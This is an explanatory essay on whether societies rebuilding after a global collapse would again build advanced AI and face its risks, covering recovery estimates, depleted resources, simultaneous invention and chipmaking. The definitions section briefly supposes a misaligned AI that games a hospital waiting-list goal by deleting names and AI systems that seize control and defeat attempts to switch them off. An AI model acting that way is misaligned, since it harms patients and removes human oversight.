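# Would a civilisation recovering from collapse face advanced AI risk again?

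## What does it mean to face AI risk a second time?

Companies are building AI systems that may match or exceed people at most kinds of work, and some researchers fear that people could lose control of them. A disaster such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy modern civilisation without killing everyone. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry and then computers, they might build advanced AI and again risk losing control of it.

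Two writers have done the most to develop this idea. One writes as Arepo on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site about how to do the most good, and has published on the subject since 2022. The other is the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, who took it up in late 2025. Both start from an older view of what humanity would lose in a collapse, and both use terms that other writers have used loosely.

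### The main terms

*Civilisational collapse* is a worldwide loss of population, industry and institutions that some people survive. A pandemic that killed nine in ten people and left the rest farming by hand without electricity would be an example. The fall of a single empire would not count, because it isn't worldwide. The EA Forum's reference entry adds that the decline must last a long time.

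*Recovery* means regaining roughly today's level of technology after a collapse, as when people in 2600 again make microchips and jet aircraft. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) found that writers had used the word for anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds. A recovered society would not match any particular year of the past. For example, Arepo quotes Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a book about restarting civilisation, who pictures old-fashioned windmills generating electricity for local grids.

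An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-run potential. A collapse without recovery would be one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. Whether a collapse is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what happens afterwards, possibly centuries later, so the people living through it could not know whether it was one. Greaves makes the same point about a world dictatorship that looks permanent when it begins.

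The *time of perils* is the period in which humanity can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so. Arepo dates the present one from 1945, when the first nuclear bombs exploded. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets whose inhabitants discover science, gain the power to wreck their world, and then either limit that power or perish. *Existential security* is the lasting condition that would follow, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. A civilisation with many self-sufficient settlements in space, and sensors cheap enough to catch every new pathogen early, might be an example. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, the researcher Carl Shulman predicts that if civilisation survives, the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries. His reasons include those two developments and aligned AI that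 blocks threats from misaligned AI.

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. One example would be AI that did the work of human researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The literature also uses *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* for AI that far exceeds them.

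*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list might delete names instead of finding ways to treat patients sooner. In a *misaligned AI takeover*, AI systems with goals people did not intend gain control that people cannot take back. For example, systems that run a country's factories and armed forces could pursue an aim nobody gave them and defeat every attempt to switch them off. A takeover need not cause extinction. MacAskill thinks that the human species survives in most cases where AI disempowers it, and that the AI goes on to settle other stars. On his view the issue is who guides the future, so a takeover, unlike a collapse, may offer no second chance.

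### Collapse as a delay

The older view goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the biggest gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater". Survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation within centuries, and humanity might then flourish for billions of years, a future that extinction would remove.

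Longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now, concluded that preventing extinction matters far more than preventing a collapse with survivors, because such a collapse only delays the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that even a ten-million-year delay would make little relative difference to the value of settling the universe. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that civilisation would probably recover from even very severe catastrophes. If 99.9% of people died, leaving about 8 million, he would still put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%.

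This reasoning depends on the assumption, seldom stated, that the danger ends once a civilisation regains today's technology. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, guesses that people assume this because they think a recovered civilisation has done the hard part, and that the first rise of technology proves humanity can repeat it as often as necessary. But the first rise shows only that people can get from farming to nuclear weapons and computers. Nobody has yet got safely through the period that follows.

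A simple model shows how much depends on that last stretch. In the philosophy paper *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad considers a case in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. A civilisation can therefore expect the vast future in Parfit's comparison only if its risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. Even on the view that risk will fall this way, survivors of a collapse preserve that future only if their descendants also get through a time of perils.

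### Collapse as a rerun

A society that regained today's technology would return to the point where AI becomes dangerous and go through the riskiest period of its development again. If it could make the chips of the 2020s, it would have much of what it needed to build transformative AI, and nuclear and biological weapons would also be within its reach.

Arepo's 2022 essay examined what "recovery" from a catastrophe should mean. Arepo wrote that the question is how likely civilisation is to reach the stars afterwards, not whether it could reinvent the iPhone. Arepo added that the literature had hardly discussed the possibility of further collapses, perhaps many of them, or how much harder it might be to get from restored industry to a secure interstellar civilisation than to restore industry in the first place. Arepo then built models in which civilisation moves between states such as preindustrial,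 industrial and perilous, with a probability attached to each move. A later version, *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023), separates the present time of perils, to which humanity can never return, from all future ones, so that users can make the later periods more or less dangerous than ours.

By 2025, Arepo defined recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the ability to cause one's own collapse, so a civilisation that recovers can by definition cause its own collapse again. In an essay that year, Arepo focused on how each civilisation uses the easiest ores and fuels, which makes the next one develop more slowly and spend more years exposed to danger. One of Arepo's earlier models had already accounted for resources. AI is only one of the dangers Arepo lists, along with nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and the deliberate redirection of asteroids.

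In "Rerunning the Time of Perils", MacAskill describes a world that survives the arrival of superintelligence and then suffers what he calls a *catastrophic setback*, a catastrophe that sets its technology back at least 100 years. A pandemic or a war between states armed with AI could cause one. The people who rebuild would have to develop advanced AI and solve alignment again, probably without most of the earlier knowledge. He calls the extra existential risk from possible setbacks *Sisyphus risk*, after the king in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever, though MacAskill does not expect the setbacks to go on for ever.

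The text is a work-in-progress draft, and the way it was written affects how much readers can rely on it. MacAskill wrote it for a progress meeting at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for transformative AI, and posted it on the Forum for public comment. He also used it to test how much AI could speed up his writing. He used AI wherever he could, went from the basic idea to the draft in about a day, and invited readers to point out where this showed.

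One commenter noticed that the draft is inconsistent about when the dangerous period ends. In one place it ends with robust security, with stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good world governance, and elsewhere it ends as soon as AGI arrives. MacAskill agreed that this was a mistake and replied that the relevant moment is when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence. He added that concepts often shift in this way in AI-written text. Another commenter suggested that a ten-year setback might be enough to force a rerun of much of the danger. A participant who agreed that shorter setbacks matter thought the 100-year line was not quite right, and proposed asking instead whether a society that has built aligned superintelligence loses all of it. The draft's figures are best read as illustrations, and several of the strongest points on both sides are in the comments.

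### The steps and their probabilities

A civilisation that collapsed would face AI risk again only if enough people survived and their descendants rebuilt industry, then computers, then advanced AI. They would then either keep control of it or lose it. Failure at an earlier step can also be disastrous, since a humanity that never regained industry would have suffered a slower existential catastrophe. A society that regained today's technology but chose not to build advanced AI would not be in that position, though it would still have other dangers to manage.

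Four probabilities describe this sequence. The *first run* is the present attempt to get through the development of advanced AI, and *p1* is the probability that it ends in existential catastrophe. The *second run* is a recovered civilisation's attempt, and *p2* is the probability that it ends the same way. The probability of a catastrophic setback after humanity survives the first run is *q*, and the probability that a collapsed civilisation never recovers is *n*. MacAskill estimates that the chance of recovery is well over 95% even if 99.9% of people die, which puts *n* below 5%. In one illustration for AI risk, he sets *p1* at 5%, *p2* at 20% and *q* at 10%. Most of the disagreement is about *p2*, because nobody knows what a recovered society would remember, what resources it would have, or how careful it would be.

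The timing of the collapse also matters. If civilisation collapses before it develops advanced AI, the recovered society would be the first to go through the transition. After a later collapse, people would have to build such systems and keep control of them again, even though their ancestors had already done so.

Many authors take *p1* from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, published in *The Precipice* (2020).

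| Source of risk | Ord's estimate (2020), next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | about 1 in 6 |

MacAskill uses the total, roughly 17%, as *p1* in one of his worked examples. Ord tells readers not to treat his estimates as completely objective, and explains that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). The estimates also predate the language models that now dominate AI. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from nuclear war had grown since the book and that the picture for pandemics was mixed.

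Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, and estimates of collapse can be much higher. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war a hundred times lower than that from AI, but Arepo doubts that Ord thinks a nuclear catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than an AI catastrophe. The gap makes more sense if Ord expects humanity to recover from a nuclear war, so that only the small chance of extinction or permanent ruin counts. MacAskill reads the estimates similarly, as mainly about direct, extinction-like outcomes. On that reading, the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war leaves out any danger the survivors' descendants would face when they built advanced AI.

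## Would the survivors rebuild an industrial society?

The survivors' descendants could lose control of advanced AI only if they first rebuilt factories and power grids and resumed mass production. Most researchers who have looked at the question expect that they would, given enough time. Their reasons are strongest if the collapse happens soon and recovery takes a few centuries.

### Estimates of the chance of recovery

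MacAskill puts the chance of recovery from a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people at well over 95%, but this estimate depends on fuel. In a note to *What We Owe the Future* that Arepo quotes, he puts the chance at 95% or more with current natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. By these estimates, the chance of no recovery, *n*, is at most 5% today and more than 10% once those fuels are gone.

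The researcher Luisa Rodriguez worked out her figures step by step in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later. MacAskill advised on the project and Lewis Dartnell supervised it, so her work is not an independent check on theirs. She takes a severe case, in which survivors lose both industry and farming and return to hunting and gathering, and asks how long their descendants would take to industrialise.

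She begins with the roughly 10,000 years that people took to get from farming to industry. One case cannot show whether that was typical. In her main scenario the average wait is 10,000 years. In a pessimistic one Britain was lucky, industry would have come so early in only one rerun of history in ten, and the average wait is 90,000 years. She then shortens both waits, because survivors would inherit things that early farmers lacked, and guesses how much each would speed them up:

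| What changes the pace | Rodriguez's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Materials (leftover goods, minus depleted resources) | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Together these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first rise of industry. This shortens the wait to 100 to 3,700 years in the main scenario and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first rise, so it could take longer.

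Finally she compares the wait with the risk that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity first.

| Yearly chance of natural extinction | Chance of recovery, main scenario | Chance of recovery, pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 81–99% | 32–93% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.6–99.99% | 97–99.9% |

The percentages match the formula *E*/(*E* + *T*) for the chance that industry comes before natural extinction, where *T* is the average wait for industry and *E* is the average wait for natural extinction. In the lowest entry, *T* is 30,000 years and *E* is 14,000 years, which gives 14,000/44,000, or 32%.

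Rodriguez's headline range, 97% to 99.99%, uses only the lower extinction rate, which is based on how long the whole genus *Homo* has survived. The higher rate is based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* and is an upper bound. Both rates come from a 2019 paper, which concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000, the lowest entry in the table would be 74%.

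A more serious problem is that the formula makes industry certain to return if humanity lasts long enough. It ignores the possibility that a society stays preindustrial for good, perhaps because the climate no longer suits farming. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and said she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely than she had while working on it.

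### What survivors would start with

A 99.9% population loss would leave 8 million people, twice the world population in 10,000 BC, going by the figures in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*. A 99% loss would leave some 80 million, roughly the population in 2500 BC.

MacAskill, crediting the researcher Matthew van der Merwe, notes that the comparison is flawed because a population that has always been small differs from a large one that has just shrunk. Eight million people used to shops, pumps and hospitals would be worse prepared than eight million practised foragers. Rodriguez still thinks some would survive. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, she rejected the main scenarios in which a collapse would eventually kill everyone, including one with a ten-year nuclear winter.

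Farming would probably come back quickly. People in several parts of the world took it up independently, within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that farming arises readily once the climate is stable. Survivors would also have crops that earlier farmers spent thousands of years breeding from wild plants, and vaults around the world hold seeds for some of them. Manure, wood ash and crushed bones would work as fertiliser. She estimates that with crop rotation and fairly simple machinery, one farm worker could support five other people, about as many as in Britain after its agricultural revolution.

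Boiled water, latrines, soap, and a drink of sugar, salt and clean water for people with diarrhoea would help the population grow, and all need little technology. At 0.04% growth a year, the average between 10,000 BC and 1700, 8 million people would take about 5,800 years to become 80 million, compared with about 230 years at 1%. Without knowledge of these measures, survivors could fall into a food trap, in which they grow just enough to live on, so nobody dares risk a harvest on a new method, and the population stays too small to produce many new ideas.

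Rodriguez expects the survivors to rebuild an industrial society mainly because they would still have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and she counts some 700,000 in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. MacAskill, using limited data, estimates at least 230,000. Even if the lower number is right, books on germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry would likely survive a nuclear war somewhere.

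Tacit knowledge, practical skill that isn't fully written down, is harder to keep. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and the Tasmanians gradually stopped making complex tools. Bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. Rodriguez explains this loss with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea that most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, and only a large group is likely to include the few who do better. She therefore expects survivors to lose skills while their numbers are low and regain them as the population grows.

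Survivors would also have scrap. In the 1980s one machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. During the Bosnian War, people without mains power made floating generators out of car alternators. Toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to produce the first precise metal screw thread, but survivors could use a single salvaged lead screw to cut many more. Buildings would be less useful, since modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after about twenty years.

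### Industry has arisen only once

In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari argued that industrialisation may have been to some extent a matter of luck, and that survivors could well recover farming and go no further. Many societies developed farming independently, but only one developed industrial mass production. China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients of an industrial revolution, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but neither had one.

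*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020), a summary of the talk, offers a different explanation for why there was only one industrial revolution. Farming spread slowly, so other regions had millennia to invent it themselves, whereas industry spread within decades and reached other societies before they could develop their own. On this account, we would expect a single industrial revolution even if industry is not especially unlikely to develop.

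Historians disagree about what caused Britain to industrialise, so they cannot settle whether survivors would do it again. Some think that a growing market of people with money to spend was enough, and that Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Song China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons, before its growth stalled in the 13th century. Others think that abundant natural resources, often from colonies, were also necessary. A third group adds a culture and institutions that rewarded invention, which would make the British conditions rarer. Rodriguez adopts this last view to be cautious, but she points out that it doesn't establish how rare those conditions were.

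The history of the Americas is the strongest evidence for Jebari's worry. MacAskill concedes that by 1500 American societies had farmed for thousands of years but were nowhere near industrial technology, and that nobody knows whether they would have developed it.

But survivors would start with knowledge that those societies lacked. David Manheim, in a reply to MichaelA, argued that early inventors mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. People who had seen the wrecks of aircraft, or heard that billions of people once talked instantly across oceans, would know what they were trying to make. This seems to me the best answer to the lucky-shot argument, though it removes only one obstacle, since survivors who knew that steel was possible would still need the fuel to make it.

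Some groups might reject technology if it had caused the collapse. Rodriguez doubts that all of them would, or that they would keep it up for centuries. Governments have banned particular technologies, but she could not think of one that every country had banned despite having no working substitute. A low-tech society would also find it hard to enforce a ban worldwide.

### How past populations recovered

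Archaeologists have measured how long smaller past populations took to recover from declines. Riris and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the past 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive. The researchers fitted a long-run trend to each population and looked for times when the number of finds dropped below it. Every region had declines, most of which took 100 to 500 years to reverse, though the longest lasted about 2,000 years. Populations that had declined more often tended to recover faster.

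This is good evidence that human groups recover from large losses, but poor evidence about recovery from a global industrial collapse. The dates track population size, and a population can return to its old size without regaining a lost technology. The declines were also regional, and they affected foragers and farmers who did not depend on worldwide supply chains and whose neighbours often came through unharmed. The finding about frequent declines is also discouraging, because industrial civilisation has almost no experience of collapse.

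Better-known recoveries have the same limitation. Hiroshima had somewhere between 255,000 and 343,000 people before the atomic bomb and about 357,000 ten years later, but the rest of Japan helped it rebuild. China has cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in about fifty years, using technology and knowledge from countries that were already industrial. After a worldwide collapse there would be no such countries. The fall of Rome is a closer comparison, but it was gradual and left much of the world untouched. Even so, the city of Rome did not pass a million inhabitants again until the 1930s.

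### Coal, metal, phosphorus and climate

Dartnell thinks that industrialising without coal would be very difficult. Making steel, brick and cement takes great heat, which people have mostly got from fossil fuels, and much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach has already been burned. Muscle would be a poor substitute for these fuels. An average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, and Dartnell calculates that supplying it with muscle would take 14 horses and more than 100 people working around the clock.

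Rodriguez believes that enough easily mined coal remains for another attempt at industrialisation. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, the world's largest, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so mining it doesn't require very advanced technology. Survivors in wooded regions could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal.

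One mine would help only the people who could reach it or trade with those who did. Charcoal needs a lot of woodland, and industrial Britain turned to coal partly because coal was easier to get than timber. Still, the mine shows that a lack of coal would not be the obstacle to rebuilding if civilisation collapsed now. Each further decade of mining makes that less certain, which is why MacAskill's estimate falls when he assumes the easily accessible fuel is gone.

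Survivors might at first have easier access to metal than their ancestors did, because refined metal would be lying on the surface. Arepo accepts this but argues that salvage would help only once. Arepo suggests that much of the metal ever refined will have corroded into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years, and that recycling would use up the rest. If each round of recycling lost 5% of the metal, half would be gone after about 13 rounds, or 130 years for a society that depended on scrap and recycled it every ten years. Gathering scrap from across hundreds of miles would also cost more than mining a concentrated ore.

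Arepo offers these numbers as illustrations, and the 500 years looks too short for some metals. That figure comes from a passage in Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* in which stainless steel cookware is still solid after five centuries. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years. Some of the metal lost in recycling could also be recovered, because much of it ends up in slag, though extracting it takes extra energy.

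Rodriguez and Arepo disagree less than they seem to. Rodriguez doubts that the Earth holds enough resources for many collapses and recoveries, and Arepo expects scrap to be useful if rebuilding starts within a few centuries. But Rodriguez applies the same speed-up to a recovery that takes 100 years and to one that takes 33,000, even though books in dry climates last for centuries and most scrap would not last much longer. A society that was still preindustrial after 2,000 years would have lost most of what was supposed to help it, so a slow recovery would probably be slower than she estimates.

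Modern farming takes phosphorus, which crops need, from rock and lets much of it wash into rivers and the sea, where it is too thinly spread to collect without very advanced technology. Rodriguez thinks that mineral deposits will not meaningfully limit farming for several centuries, and small farms could use bones in the meantime. The problem would come later, for a society that needed phosphorus on an industrial scale and found the best deposits gone. People have already mined most of the easy volcanic deposits of sulphur, which is needed for the acid used to make fertilisers and batteries, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes better chemistry.

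Arepo combines these obstacles into resource friction, a factor for how much slower development becomes after each collapse. The obstacles are more likely to delay the return of industry than to prevent it.

Climate change might do worse, and it is the main reason Rodriguez gives for her later pessimism. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels, so humanity might be stuck for millennia. MacAskill agrees that the heat would last, and his best guess is that after ten thousand years the world would be about as warm as when emissions stopped. He is less worried about crops, since even with fifteen degrees of warming North America, Europe and China would stay below the temperatures that kill the main food plants. But this argument leaves out climate stability, which seems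 to have made farming possible in the first place, and barely covers crop yields. Neither writer gives a probability for lasting stagnation caused by warming, so the usual figures for *n* may be too low for a collapse that follows decades of further emissions.

### Would it resemble the present one?

Jebari also asked in the talk how similar a re-emerged civilisation would be to one that had never collapsed. In the discussion afterwards, MichaelA and Manheim expected much the same technologies to return, though by a somewhat different and faster path, since people would know what they were working towards. Manheim reasoned that inventions depend on one another. Most machines of the 1800s need good metal, and making it in quantity needs large-scale industry. He had low confidence in this view.

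They were less sure about politics. Manheim expected markets and some form of democracy to come back, because centuries of thought have produced no clearly better alternative. MichaelA thought this less certain, because free markets and democracies first developed in a world without modern weapons or communications, and there is no precedent for them emerging where most countries are already both authoritarian and technologically advanced.

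Manheim had a related worry about central control. He argued that markets are good at discovering what is worth building, while dictatorships may be better at pursuing a known goal. A society rebuilding from the ruins of this one would already know much of its goal.

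## Would a rebuilt industrial society make computers and advanced AI again?

A rebuilt industrial society would very probably make computers again. Advanced AI is less certain, because the chips it needs take more specialists, trade and money than almost anything else people make. Konrad Zuse finished the first working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, and OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 82 years later. A rebuilt society would have to repeat that development before it faced AI risk, although remembered methods could shorten the last part.

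### Was the computer an accident?

Technological determinism is the view that each technology leads to the next, largely regardless of what anyone intends. On this view, a society with telephones, radio and electric motors would sooner or later build computers. The usual evidence is simultaneous invention, in which people independently invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, including the thermometer, with at least six inventors, and the telescope, with nine claimants, according to *Simultaneous Invention*. Brian Potter examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 for his essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* and also found simultaneous invention common.

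Several groups built early computing machines at around the same time. In Germany, Konrad Zuse built a computer from telephone relays, knowing almost nothing of similar work abroad. George Stibitz made relay calculators from 1937 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had an electronic machine for solving equations at Iowa State College by 1942. In Britain, Tommy Flowers and his team built Colossus, which began helping to break German ciphers in early 1944. Engineers in Philadelphia completed ENIAC in 1945 to calculate artillery tables.

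These teams were not fully independent. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, had visited Atanasoff in 1941, and every team used parts that the telephone and radio industries already mass-produced. Wartime governments funded Colossus and ENIAC. A century earlier, Charles Babbage had designed a programmable mechanical computer, but nobody built it and hardly anyone continued his work. So computers seem to follow soon after cheap relays and valves, once someone needs to do a lot of calculation. A rebuilt industrial society would have both the parts and the need. The need wouldn't have to come from a world war, since the United States had been using punched-card machines to count its census since 1890.

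*Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025), a paper on designing digital systems, distinguishes macro-contingency, which concerns whether a major outcome such as the computer ever happens anywhere, from micro-contingency, which concerns whether a smaller outcome happens in a particular place. Chance may well have decided that Konrad Zuse built a working computer in Berlin in 1941. But a recovered world needs only one society to build computers at some point, and others could then copy it.

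Some critics think the famous cases of simultaneous invention are exaggerated. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invented almost every major technology at nearly the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) examines several of his examples and accepts none of them as near-simultaneous. This dispute matters much less for recovery than for patents, where a few months can decide who gets paid, because a recovering society would do just as well with a second inventor who came thirty years later.

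### Which ideas would come back?

Lists of coincidences leave out the discoveries that had no second finder. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get round this with citation data. For each paper they calculated

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

where *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. A high *D* means that the new paper has displaced the work it built on. The team took 12,564 much-cited papers with *D* above 0.2 and looked for groups that had displaced the same predecessor. The theory of computing supplies one of their examples. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof, and either version could have become the standard one.

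Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen. But scientists who displace the same earlier work have read the same literature, so the finding is about the next step within a connected scientific community. A recovering society might take a long time to rebuild such a community.

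The economist Matt Clancy is more cautious in *How common is independent discovery?* Studies of academic work suggest that someone else makes the same discovery at about the same time in only 2% to 3% of cases. If that were also the yearly chance that somebody takes up an abandoned idea, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody took it up for twenty years. Ideas that look important attract more people. If the yearly chance were 10%, the chance of twenty years of neglect would fall to 12%.

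Clancy also looks at the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. After contact resumed, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years discovered that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. Clancy infers that the main trunk of science and technology is robust but the smaller branches are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later.

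A rebuilt society with good computers but no memory of ours might overlook neural networks, the method behind today's AI, for decades. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons in 1943, but most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks for long stretches before 2012. People who knew that machines had once written essays and held conversations would have a reason to keep trying.

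AI research itself provides only weak evidence that a rebuilt society would invent the same methods again. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists five independent inventions of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh how much each word bears on the others. Four remain under a stricter rule that requires different fields of application and no shared authors. But these inventions come from a research community of about twenty major groups that read one another's papers, so they show little about what people who had seen none of that work would invent.

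### Did chips depend on unusual funding?

ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second, far too few for anything like modern AI. Reaching modern speeds required the transistor, a tiny electronic switch with no moving parts, and then the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon.

The case for luck is stronger for the transistor and the chip than for the computer. Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947 with money from a telephone monopoly. Such laboratories, some of which employed hundreds of researchers with doctorates, were a recent invention. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) traces how their arrival in the United States changed who inventors were, what they invented and where they worked. Chip makers were also lucky in their customers. In 1962 the American missile and space programmes bought essentially every chip that American firms sold,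 at prices few private buyers would have paid. Without the monopoly and the Cold War, chips might have come much later.

Independent inventions are some evidence that a rebuilt society would make computers again. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker built a transistor in France in 1948 without knowing about the one at Bell Labs. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both applied for patents on integrated circuits in 1959, but they worked in the same country and hoped to sell to the same customers, so their case adds little. The French transistor is better evidence, but the two teams had the same idea partly because two governments had funded wartime research on crystal detectors for radar.

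A recovered society could skip much of that groundwork if it knew that silicon switches work. The Soviet Union did make chips, though its industry stayed years behind even with American chips to copy, a large educated population and a government willing to spend heavily. A lag of ten or even fifty years would delay the return of AI but not prevent it.

### What a chip industry needs

A chip factory needs steady electricity. A wafer, the thin silicon disc that carries the chips, spends weeks going through hundreds of steps, and a power cut can ruin everything in progress. Samsung's factory in Texas lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal output. Even with a poor national grid, a small society could protect a single factory by giving it its own dam and batteries.

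Pure silicon is harder to make. Furnace workers heat quartz with carbon to get silicon about 98% pure, but chips can tolerate only about one foreign atom in a billion. To remove the remaining impurities, chemists turn the silicon into a liquid compound, distil it repeatedly, and let pure silicon build up on a hot rod from the vapour. This takes corrosive gases and a lot of power, so it suits a country that already has a good chemical industry. A poorer country could start with germanium, as the first transistor makers did. Germanium melts at a much lower temperature and is easier to purify, but it is scarce, and germanium transistors work badly when hot.

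The pure silicon then has to become a single crystal. In a method that Jan Czochralski discovered in 1916, a worker dips a small seed crystal into molten silicon and slowly draws it out while turning it, and a larger crystal grows beneath it. A saw then cuts the crystal into wafers. A modest workshop could make small wafers this way. The crucible is the difficult part, because it must not contaminate the molten silicon. Most quartz pure enough for crucibles now comes from mines around one town in North Carolina.

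Lithography prints the circuit on the wafer. A technician coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light on it through a patterned mask, washes away part of the film and etches the uncovered areas, then repeats the process for each layer. Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its finest details were about 10 micrometres wide, roughly a tenth the width of a hair. The hobbyist Sam Zeloof has made chips with details of that size in his parents' garage, though he bought ready-made wafers and second-hand equipment. The finest details on today's chips are nearly a thousand times smaller. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and it relies on a network of suppliers in many countries that no small population could support.

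Doping, the next requirement, gives each part of the silicon its electrical properties. Factories add traces of boron or phosphorus, either by heating the wafer to about 1,000°C in a gas that contains the element or by firing charged atoms of it into the surface. Most societies that can make good steel could also use the heating method.

A single speck of dust at any of these steps can break a circuit, so clean rooms keep dust out with fans and very fine filters. A small filtered workspace may be enough for chips with details 10 micrometres wide, but today's chips need air far cleaner than that of an operating theatre.

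Precision matters as much as cleanliness. Each mask must line up with the pattern beneath it to within a fraction of the pattern's smallest detail, which takes accurate screws, sliding tables and lenses. In the 1960s technicians aligned masks by hand under a microscope. A recovering society with the machine tools of that decade could do the same.

Finally, a rebuilt society would need enough buyers to pay for a chip factory. A factory costs nearly as much to build whether it makes a thousand chips or a hundred million, so chips become cheap only when a very large number of people buy them. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments might delay AI, describes the industry as extremely centralised for this sort of reason. A leading factory now costs well over $10 billion. A country of ten million farmers and craftsmen could perhaps pay for a few hand-made chips for its army, but not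 for a factory like that.

A society could still do a lot with older chips. Wong and Plummer (2023) note that less than 5% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 2019 was for chips below 10 nanometres, the most advanced class at the time. They add that a complete electronic system needs memory and storage as well as processors, and often sensors and power devices. A recovering society would therefore need several kinds of factory, though none would have to match today's best.

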